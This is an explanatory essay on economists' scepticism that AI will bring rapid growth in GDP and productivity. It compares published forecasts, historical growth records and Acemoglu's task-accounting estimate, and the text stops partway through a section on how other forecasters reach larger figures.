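# Why Economists Doubt That AI Will Bring Rapid Growth in GDP and Productivity

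## Growth, productivity and the range of AI forecasts

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth. Most economists expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, or about one point if the technology advances very fast. Some AI researchers and a minority of economists think growth of 10 to 30% a year is possible, compared with about 2% in rich countries today. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about AI and how economies work, and part comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

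### What growth and productivity measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation.

An economy produces more when people work more hours or when they produce more in each hour. GDP therefore equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and for small changes the growth rates simply add up:

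growth in GDP ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, so hours worked have grown by about 1% a year. Productivity growth has been a little slower over the last decade, at 1.8% a year, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

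Forecasts about AI mostly concern output per hour, but a fall in total hours worked can cancel the effect of higher productivity on GDP. Suppose that AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.5% a year, while total hours, until then steady, start to shrink by 0.7% a year because some people lose their jobs and do not find others. GDP then grows by 1.8% a year, as before.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. If GDP grows by 2.5% in a year, hours worked by 1%, and the stock of machines, buildings and software by 3%, economists weight labour and capital by their shares of national income, roughly two thirds and one third. The two inputs then account for about 1.7 points of GDP growth (two thirds of 1% plus a third of 3%), and the remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. Economists usually attribute TFP growth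 to better technology and organisation, though it also includes measurement error. Labour productivity grows by 1.5% in the same year, faster than TFP, because each worker also has more equipment.

The distinction between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because firms are buying a great deal of equipment for it. Investment in data centres can raise output per hour without raising TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes solid gains in labour productivity but only modest growth in TFP in recent US figures.

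Forecasts also differ in whether they measure TFP or labour productivity. Higher TFP makes new investment more profitable, and that investment gives each worker more capital. If labour's share of income is two thirds, labour productivity eventually rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimates AI's contribution to annual growth in the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity.

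### Percentages, levels and rates

Growth that goes from 2% to 3% rises by one percentage point, which is a 50% increase. A headline that AI will "raise growth by 1%" could therefore mean a move from 2% to 3% or only from 2% to 2.02%.

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) expects AI to make US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years once its use is widespread, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation of such estimates. Ten years of that extra growth would leave output per hour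 about 16% higher, roughly ten times the GDP gain that Arnon expects.

Arnon's 1.5% is a level effect, meaning that AI raises output once, over some years. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. The two can look identical for a long time. If AI makes an economy 15% larger after ten years than it would have been, it adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, with compounding (1.014 to the tenth power is about 1.15). If the baseline, the growth rate expected from past trends, is 2%, the economy grows by about 3.4% a year for a decade. In the eleventh year it grows by 2% again. People remain 15% richer than they would have been, but AI no longer adds to growth.

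*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a technology with a level effect. Productivity growth rose while households and firms were installing bulbs and fell back once everyone had them. The paper uses the dynamo and the microscope as examples of technologies whose effects last longer. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive.

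In Arnon's projection, AI behaves much more like the light bulb. It adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and then declines because firms run out of tasks where using AI is profitable. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points remains because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster and come to make up more of the economy. Output keeps rising relative to the path without AI, and is nearly 3% above it by 2055 and 3.7% above it by 2075.

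Economists disagree about whether AI will also have a growth effect. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, treat the boost to growth from automating ordinary production as temporary, as Arnon does. They add that AI could permanently raise the growth rate by helping to produce new ideas, but they decline to quantify this effect and leave it out of their estimates.

Compounding also explains why small differences in growth rates matter so much. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate number of years an economy takes to double in size. At 2.5% a year it doubles in 28 years, and at 3.5% in 20, so one extra percentage point, if it lasts, shortens the doubling time by eight years. At 30% the rule gives about 2.3 years, slightly below the exact answer of 2.6.

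In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. That is about ten times the present rate.

### The published forecasts

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, and estimates that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. GDP would rise more, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade according to MIT, because firms would also invest more.

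Aghion and Bunel estimate AI's effect on productivity growth in two ways. If AI raises productivity growth as much as the digital boom of the late 1990s did in the United States, or as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. When they instead use Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence, they get 0.68 points a year of TFP growth, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's own result is about 0.07 points a year. Because the formula is the same, the tenfold gap between 0.68 and 0.07 comes entirely from the different inputs.

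A later OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), raises the organisation's upper estimate of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States, where knowledge-intensive services like finance are a large part of the economy.

The largest growth figures come from conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a stated scenario came true. An unconditional forecast gives what the forecaster expects after weighing all the possibilities. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate a model economy in which machines eventually perform every task that humans can, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Output in the model grows by about 2% a year if automation continues at its historical pace, and by 18%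 a year once automation is complete. Korinek and Suh attach no probability to their scenarios, but Davidson does for his. He calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and the forum post *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* quotes him as putting at least 10% on AI bringing it about this century.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Level or yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
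| Acemoglu | at most 0.66% | US TFP | Level, after ten years |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 1.5% | US TFP and GDP | Level, by 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points | US TFP | Added each year for ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.4–0.9 points | US labour productivity | Added each year for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | 0.8–1.3 points | Labour productivity | Added each year for ten years |
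| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 points (0.07–1.24) | TFP | Added each year for ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | US labour productivity | Added each year for ten years after wide adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Output of a model economy | Total yearly growth after full automation |
| Davidson | over 30% | Gross world product | Total yearly growth, possibly by 2100 |

Writers often rank these figures against each other even though they measure different things. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares an earlier version of Acemoglu's estimate, 0.71%, with Korinek and Suh's 18% and reports a 25-fold difference. But 0.71% is the gain over a whole decade, while 18% is the growth in a single year. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 percentage points per year, which makes the ratio closer to 250. Even that ratio means little, because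 Acemoglu's figure is an addition to TFP growth in the actual United States, while Korinek and Suh's is the total growth of a simulated economy with no work left that only humans can do.

The same article contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with OECD models that "barely break 0.5%". Here the mix-up has the opposite effect, making the two forecasts look further apart than they are. A figure near 0.5 fits the OECD's estimates for TFP, but the Goldman Sachs figure is for labour productivity. The OECD's 2024 range for labour productivity reaches 0.9 points, and its 2025 range reaches 1.3.

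A fairer way to compare the forecasts is by how much AI would raise the measured quantity over ten years. The increase is under 1% for Acemoglu and 1.5% for Arnon. The OECD's 2024 figures for labour productivity compound to between 4 and 9%, and Goldman Sachs's to about 16%. After a decade, an economy growing 18% a year would be more than four times as large as if it had grown 2% a year. At 30% a year, it would be almost fourteen times its starting size.

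### Who the sceptics are

The mainstream view is held by academic economists who study productivity and by forecasters at central banks, budget offices and bodies such as the OECD. Their central estimates of what AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade mostly fall between 0.1 and one percentage point. The US Congressional Budget Office has added 0.1 points a year to its forecast of TFP growth because of AI, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London is near the top of the range. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as one point to US labour productivity growth, according to MS2Discovery's summary of his talk, *AI as an innovation*.

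Even the economists who produce these estimates have not settled on a figure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, call it critical for monetary policy to know whether the impact is 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The OECD economists' highest estimate of the yearly gain in US TFP growth rose from 0.6 points in 2024 to about 0.7 in a review of the evidence by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, and 0.9 in Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. The papers use different methods, so these increases are not a clean trend.

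Economists also disagree about explosive growth, which several leading growth theorists take seriously as a possibility. In a 2019 study that Korinek and Suh treat as the foundation of the subject, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate without limit. Benjamin Jones is nonetheless sceptical, and found 30% growth implausible when he reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. Yet in an interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he granted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth".

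As that concession suggests, the forecasts differ mainly because they assume different AI capabilities. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI researchers mostly expect AGI and economists mostly do not. The low estimates consider only what recent AI models can do. An economist can therefore think that today's AI will add a tenth of a point a year and also that machines able to do all human work would transform the economy. The sceptics doubt that such machines will arrive soon, or that growth would follow as quickly as the economic models imply.

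Economists give five reasons for this doubt. Countries at the technological frontier have almost never grown several percentage points faster than their trend for long. When economists add up the money AI saves on each task it can perform, the total is small. Standard forecasts also assume that the economy will keep its present structure, with scarce human labour and unchanged institutions. In such an economy, the necessary tasks that AI cannot do limit total output, however fast the others improve. Finally, firms have needed years, sometimes decades, to reorganise their work around a new technology before it raised productivity.

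## Why several extra points of growth would be extraordinary

Economists call the richest countries in any period the frontier, and for the past century they have usually used the United States to represent it. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford University, reports that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is almost a 17-fold increase, or about 2% a year.

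US incomes have grown steadily over the long run. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows them falling in the Great Depression and recovering during and after the Second World War, but a line rising 2% a year fits the whole period well. Over the same years Americans acquired electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy said that anyone looking for electricity, modern chemistry or computing on a chart of US growth would struggle to find them. If none of those technologies lifted growth far above 2% for long, it is natural to expect that AI will not either.

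The causes of this steady growth have changed, however. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, divided US growth since the 1950s into its sources and found that several were temporary. Americans were spending more years in education, and the country was putting a rising share of resources into research. Neither increase can continue indefinitely, so growth would eventually fall below 2% unless something replaced them.

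A large contribution from AI could therefore be hard to see. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists two long-range forecasts that put US GDP growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%. If AI added a full percentage point to either, GDP would grow by 2.3% or 2.6% a year, which would not look unusual on the chart. Electricity and computers may likewise have kept growth from slowing, in which case the flat line understates their effect.

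### What earlier booms added

The best-measured technology boom is the information technology boom of the late 1990s. Karger and colleagues, citing the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, report that it "arguably" added about 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Once investment has responded, that corresponds to roughly one point of labour productivity growth, which is within Aghion and Bunel's range for past technologies. Forecasters who expect AI to add about one point a year are therefore already comparing it to the most productive technologies of the past century.

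US GDP grew faster in the post-war boom, averaging 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, according to Karger and colleagues. Output per person grew more slowly than GDP because the population was also growing, and at a faster rate than it is now. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the population to grow by only 0.3% a year over the next decade, Fortune (2026) reports. With population growth that slow, GDP could match its post-war growth only if output per person grew by about 3.7% a year, nearly double its long-run rate.

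### Why economists set catch-up growth aside

Japan, South Korea and China each grew by roughly 8 to 10% a year for long periods. Economists usually leave these cases out of the comparison because the countries started far behind the technological frontier. A poor country can buy machines already designed elsewhere, copy proven factory methods, move farm workers into industry and sell the products to richer countries. Its growth slows as it approaches the frontier and has less left to copy. The United States has no richer country to copy, so its growth depends on new inventions.

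Besiroglu, a research scientist, thinks explosive growth is likely if AI can do most human work. In his debate with Clancy, he argued that because East Asia has repeatedly had double-digit growth, no one should treat a large acceleration as nearly impossible. Clancy granted that growth had sometimes come "within sight" of the rates Besiroglu had in mind, but replied that nobody attributes the East Asian booms to a sudden influx of intelligence, which is what AI would supply.

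The East Asian record is more useful as evidence of how quickly an economy can physically expand. At 10% a year, output doubles in a little over seven years and grows almost sevenfold in twenty, and these countries built the power stations, ports, factories and housing that such growth requires. Rinehart (2024) argues in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that growth of 30% a year would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. Physical limits evidently did not stop growth of 10%, but that doesn't show whether they would stop 30%. No country has tried to grow that fast, and a fast-growing world economy could not import its equipment from a richer one, as these countries could.

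High investment helps an economy to expand this fast, and saving rates in Japan, China and Singapore exceeded those of Western countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how much investment explosive growth would need if AI systems could replace workers. In their simplest model the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

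where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. From estimates of computing prices and of the computation a human brain performs, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. The result depends heavily on that $15,000, because it presupposes software as efficient as the brain and computer hardware whose price stays the same while demand for it soars.

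### What 5% growth would require

If total hours worked grow by 0.5% a year, GDP growth of 5% requires labour productivity growth of about 4.5%, compared with roughly 2% now. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| GDP growth a year | Productivity growth needed | Output per hour after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 2.5% | 1.3 |
| 4% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
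| 10% | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 30% | about 29% | about 13 |

If labour productivity grew 4.5% a year, it would rise as much in a decade as it now does in 22 years. The extra 2.5 points of growth correspond to about 1.7 points of TFP growth, once investment has fully responded. That is around two and a half times what the IT boom added, and the economy would have to sustain it for the whole decade.

The assumption about hours is generous. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, on top of slow population growth. If job losses to AI made hours fall by 1% a year, 5% GDP growth would need productivity growth of about 6%.

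The arithmetic applies to growth that lasts. The economy could grow quickly for a year or two without such a change in productivity, for example if firms built data centres or rehired people after a recession.

### What official and private forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect growth close to the recent average. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of average US GDP growth for 2025 to 2029, from institutions including the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs and Deloitte. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, at 2.8%, comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which forecasts the results of the administration's own policies.

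CBO's figure is slightly lower. In February 2026, it projected that real GDP would grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, after growing by 2.2% in 2026. CBO (2026) attributes the 2026 growth mainly to the previous year's tax and spending law and the end of a government shutdown. The projections include an extra 0.1 points of growth a year from AI, which makes output 1% higher by 2036 than it would otherwise be, according to Fortune.

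CBO's allowance for AI has not raised its overall growth forecast, because other revisions offset it. CBO has halved its forecast of population growth since the year before, according to Fortune, and now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans by 2035. CBO (2026) describes growth after 2026 as "generally the same" as in its January 2025 projections. Third Way says CBO's average growth forecast rose from 1.6% to 1.8% and links part of the increase to AI. CBO's own comparison shows no such rise, so Third Way probably took the lower figure from a report covering a different period.

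CBO also estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2%, that is roughly 0.7% to 3.1% in real terms. Real growth of 5% a year for a decade would be far above that range.

Private forecasters have become somewhat more optimistic over the past year. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), 33 forecasters expected growth of 1.8% in 2026, 2.1% in 2027 and 1.8% in 2028. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel expected between 2.1% and 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029. The forecast for 2028 rose by at least 0.3 points in three quarters, a large change for a forecast that far ahead.

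Some of the new optimism comes from spending on AI. Economists in a Bloomberg survey in August 2026 raised their forecast for third-quarter US growth to an annualised 2.5%, partly because of business investment that includes AI (The Business Times, *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter*, 2026). A new data centre counts towards GDP while a firm is building it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. The same economists left their forecasts for later quarters, up to the end of 2027, at 2 to 2.2%.

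In the comparison by Karger and colleagues, eight projections are close to 2%, including the Federal Reserve's from 2025. In early 2026 the Fed was more optimistic than CBO, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* notes that the administration expects 3% growth a year. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2026) projects that nominal GDP will rise from $32.5 trillion in 2026 to $53.2 trillion in 2036, about 5% a year, or roughly 3% after inflation if prices rise by 2% a year.

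Even this forecast, the most optimistic of the official ones, is only about one percentage point above the others. In October 2026, CBO's director said that growth alone could steady the federal debt only if it reached 5 to 6% a year, and that relying on it was "probably not plausible" (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He was speaking about the budget, and his agency's projections already accounted for AI.

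These nine baselines are weaker evidence against a large AI effect than their number suggests. Forecasters build them largely from past trends, so their agreement at around 2% mostly reflects past growth. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also saw historical data before answering, and they often cited past growth rates as a reason for their forecasts.

### Growth over thousands of years

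The argument changes if the record starts before 1870. DeLong's chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* contains estimates of world population and output per person since 5000 BC. Multiplying the two gives total world output, and the last column shows how fast it grew.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | Yearly growth of world output since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | $130 | |
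| 1000 BC | 50 | $160 | 0.06% |
| AD 1 | 170 | $135 | 0.1% |
| 1000 | 265 | $165 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | $175 | 0.1% |
| 1800 | 900 | $250 | 0.4% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $850 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 2,515 | $2,030 | 2.6% |

World output grew by about 0.1% a year in the five centuries before 1500 and by 1.8% a year in the nineteenth century, about 18 times as fast. Besiroglu concludes that an acceleration of the size he expects from AI would be "something of a historical norm". Growth of 2% a year would have seemed as strange to someone living in 1700 as 20 or 30% does now.

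The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration that Besiroglu and others have adopted. For most of history, the amount of food people could produce limited how many could live. More people meant more inventors, whose ideas raised food production, which allowed the population to grow further. The simplest equation for such a process is

dY/dt = aY^c

where *Y* is output, *t* is time, and *a* and *c* are constants. If *c* equals 1, output grows at a constant rate, as US output per person has since 1870. If *c* is greater than 1, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. With *c* equal to 2, for example, each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, and output would reach infinity after a finite time. No real economy can do that, so the equation can describe only a stage of growth.

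That stage ended around 1900. As people grew richer they began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. In DeLong's figures, world population growth peaked at 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1975 and then slowed. Besiroglu thinks the link between output and population explains the long acceleration, and that the end of that link explains the steady 2% growth that followed. In his view, electricity and computers could not bring the acceleration back because they did not increase the number of people who work and have ideas.

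AI could restore the feedback if it did the work of people, since a richer economy could then build more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this. They write output as

Y = AK^β

where *A* is TFP and *K* is everything the economy can build more of, now including AI workers. If doubling *K* doubles output, *β* is 1, and if scarce land or energy gets in the way, it is lower. Research raises *A*, but ideas become harder to find. From US data, the authors take it that each 1% of growth in research effort eventually brings about 0.32% of growth in TFP. Growth accelerates if 0.32 + *β* is greater than 1, so *β* has to exceed only 0.68. An economy could run into quite serious shortages and still accelerate, provided that AI can replace human labour throughout it.

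### Replies to the long-run argument

Sceptics can answer that the early data are poor. Historians have to infer output in the year 1000 from fragmentary evidence about population, wages and diet. DeLong's estimates of output per person stay between $130 and $175 for 6,500 years, so modest errors could change the pattern of growth before 1500. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a "reasonable debate" about how well models of gradual acceleration fit such data, and cite work by Roodman and by Garfinkel on the question. DeLong's own figures show growth slowing in the first millennium AD, which does not fit a smooth curve. The evidence for the acceleration since 1500 is much better, and it is enough to show that the growth rate can change.

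A more serious reply is that the feedback from population has not operated at the frontier for over a century, so the long-run trend cannot by itself predict that growth will accelerate again. That prediction also requires AI to take the place of the missing people, and data from the year 1500 have no bearing on whether it will. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026), whose steady 2% line sceptics often cite, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects tasks that are hard to automate to delay the gains.

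Growth has also rarely accelerated. Besiroglu names two accelerations in roughly 10,000 years, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution, the better documented of the two, took several generations to raise growth. According to DeLong, world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1800, about 1% in the nineteenth century and about 2% in the twentieth. A rise from 2% to 20% within a decade or two would be far more abrupt.

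With so few cases, the estimated chance that AI will accelerate growth depends on which ones a forecaster treats as comparable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has happened in *s* of *n* comparable cases, the chance that it will happen in the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Clancy compares AI with electricity, chemistry and computing, none of which made growth accelerate, so the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. Besiroglu compares it with farming and industrialisation, both of which did, so the rule gives 3/4, or 75%. Grouping all five gives 3/7, or 43%.

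A probability based on two to five cases is unreliable, and neither debater reasons this way, but their actual estimates are about as far apart. Both estimated how likely AI that could do most or all human work would be to bring growth at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy said 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu said 65%. Erdil and Besiroglu together estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

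Clancy's main reason for the lower figure is that past automation has not sped up growth. Machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand, and those workers moved to work that machines could not do. Rising wages have given firms ever more reason to automate, and the country spends far more on research than it did in 1900, yet growth has stayed at about 2% throughout. Besiroglu replies that each earlier machine took over a small part of production and required costly changes around it, whereas AI with human abilities could take over many tasks at once.

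They agree that explosive growth would most likely require machines to take over tasks much faster than in the twentieth century, or to take over essentially all tasks. If AI automates work at the twentieth-century pace, both predict that growth will stay roughly where it has been since 1870.

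## How small estimates of AI's effect are calculated

To estimate AI's effect without comparing it to a past technology, economists list the tasks that people do at work, judge which ones AI can do or speed up, estimate how much money it saves on each, and add up the savings. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method. The estimates they cite of extra labour productivity growth range from 0.12 percentage points a year (Acemoglu) to 3.5 points (the consultancy McKinsey). McKinsey's forecast is so high partly because it also covers other kinds of automation.

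### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in technology,

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP that goes to the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

In symbols, if task *i* accounts for a share *χᵢ* of GDP and the technology cuts its cost by a proportion *πᵢ*, then

ΔTFP / TFP ≈ Σ *χᵢπᵢ*

Suppose a country spends 5% of its GDP on translation, and AI cuts the cost of translating by 20%. The same translations now use 4% of GDP. The labour and equipment this frees can produce other things, so total output rises by about 1%.

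People will also buy more translations once they are cheaper, and the formula ignores the benefit they get from the extra ones. The error is small when the savings are small. If GDP is $100, the direct saving is $1. If purchases of translation rise by a tenth, customers get an extra $0.50 worth at the old price and save at most 20% on it. The average benefit is nearer 10%, because some of the new customers value a translation at barely more than it now costs. The extra purchases therefore add about $0.05 to the $1. With much larger savings, the ignored benefit grows faster than the direct saving, and the formula becomes less accurate.

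The theorem assumes competitive markets, and the formula measures the gain with the stock of capital held fixed. The formula applies whether AI replaces a worker or makes the worker faster, because the task costs less in both cases.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or create new tasks and products. He counts only the first two. He leaves out improvements to already automated work because generative AI mostly affects tasks that robots and earlier software did not take over.

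Acemoglu starts with task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, to rate 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. For each task, they estimated how much of the work AI could take over, in steps of 25%, if developers built suitable software around it. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if this estimate is above 50%. He weights each occupation by its total wages and finds that 20% of US work is exposed, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

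The next step removes tasks that AI could do but that would cost more to automate than firms would save. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, and estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all kinds of AI. The share of GDP affected falls to 4.6% (23% of 20%).

Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on experiments with real workers. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and those with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service staff resolved queries 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu uses the average of the two results, 27%. He leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. He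 thinks this result is unlikely to carry over to other work, because the task was very well defined and Copilot's developers had trained it extensively on similar code.

These experiments measure savings in labour, and firms also pay for buildings and equipment. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries where exposed tasks are common, so a 27% saving on labour reduces total cost by 14.4%. The whole calculation is

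0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

AI therefore raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or between 0.06 and 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then applies a discount for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. An easy task, such as his example of boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because many causes interact and nobody has a large, reliable record of which diagnoses were right. An AI system has to learn such a task by imitating people, and without a record of who did well it will tend to perform like the average person.

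Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the exposed tasks by the verbs in the task descriptions. "Compute" and "transcribe" indicated easy tasks, and "diagnose" and "hire" hard ones. They also labelled 500 tasks by hand and used them to train a statistical model, which classified the rest. About 73% of exposed work, measured by wages, was easy. Nobody had measured AI's savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes 7% of labour costs, half the saving in the customer service study. This lowers his estimate of the gain in TFP to 0.53%.

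The gain in GDP also depends on how much firms invest. If the capital stock grows in proportion to output, GDP gains 1.16% over the decade, or 0.93% with the discount for hard tasks. Spread over ten years, the 1.16% gain is about 0.12 points a year, the figure Haskel and Corrado cite. If AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56%.

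Acemoglu considers even 0.66% an upper bound, because the calculation assumes firms will quickly adopt AI wherever it is profitable. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms often have to reorganise before a new technology saves them money.

### Which inputs matter most

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has little effect on his estimate. Without it, the estimate rises from 0.53% to 0.66% over ten years, an increase of about 0.01 percentage points a year. But the distinction has drawn much of the attention, and AI Frontiers presents it as the first major disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek, who thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty that AI will gradually climb.

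The 23% has a far larger effect. If AI were profitable for every exposed task, the affected share of GDP would be 20% and the gain in TFP would be 2.9%, more than four times Acemoglu's estimate. AI Frontiers gives his limit on exposure as 5% of output, but that is the share left after the profitability step. The exposed share is 20%.

This input also has the weakest evidence behind it. Acemoglu concedes that extending a result about computer vision to all AI is "not an innocuous step", and he had no comparable estimate for other systems. Computer vision may be a poor guide to language models, because a factory that wants a camera to spot defects often has to pay for a custom system, whereas an office can rent a general language model that is ready to use. The true share for language models could therefore be well above 23% without being close to 100%, since the office still has to check the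 output and connect the model to its own records.

Acemoglu tested some alternatives. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, which he considers aggressive, firms could profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks, and the gain would be about 0.9%. Including the Copilot experiment has almost the same effect. The table compares these results with three further cases, which are illustrations, not forecasts.

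| Case | Share of GDP affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, discount for hard tasks | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% | 0.05 |
| Acemoglu, with the Copilot experiment | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% | 0.09 |
| Acemoglu, falling cost of AI | 6% | 14.4% | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
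| Larger saving on the same tasks | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Larger saving on twice as many tasks | 40% | 40% | 16% | 1.5 |

The formula can produce a large estimate, but only if AI brings large savings across a large share of the economy. If labour is 53.5% of costs, a 30% saving in total cost means cutting labour costs by 56%. Firms would have to match the Copilot result, the best of the three experiments, across a fifth of the economy. In the last row, they would have to cut labour costs by about 75% across two fifths of the economy within ten years.

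### How other forecasters reach larger figures

The median estimate that Aghion and Bunel get from Acemoglu's formula, 0.68 points a year, is about 7% over a decade. A larger cost saving alone could not produce that figure, because the formula would give only 4.6% even if AI did all the work in the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expects it to affect at no cost. Aghion and Bunel must therefore assume that AI affects a much larger share of GDP. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, that share would have to be nearly half.

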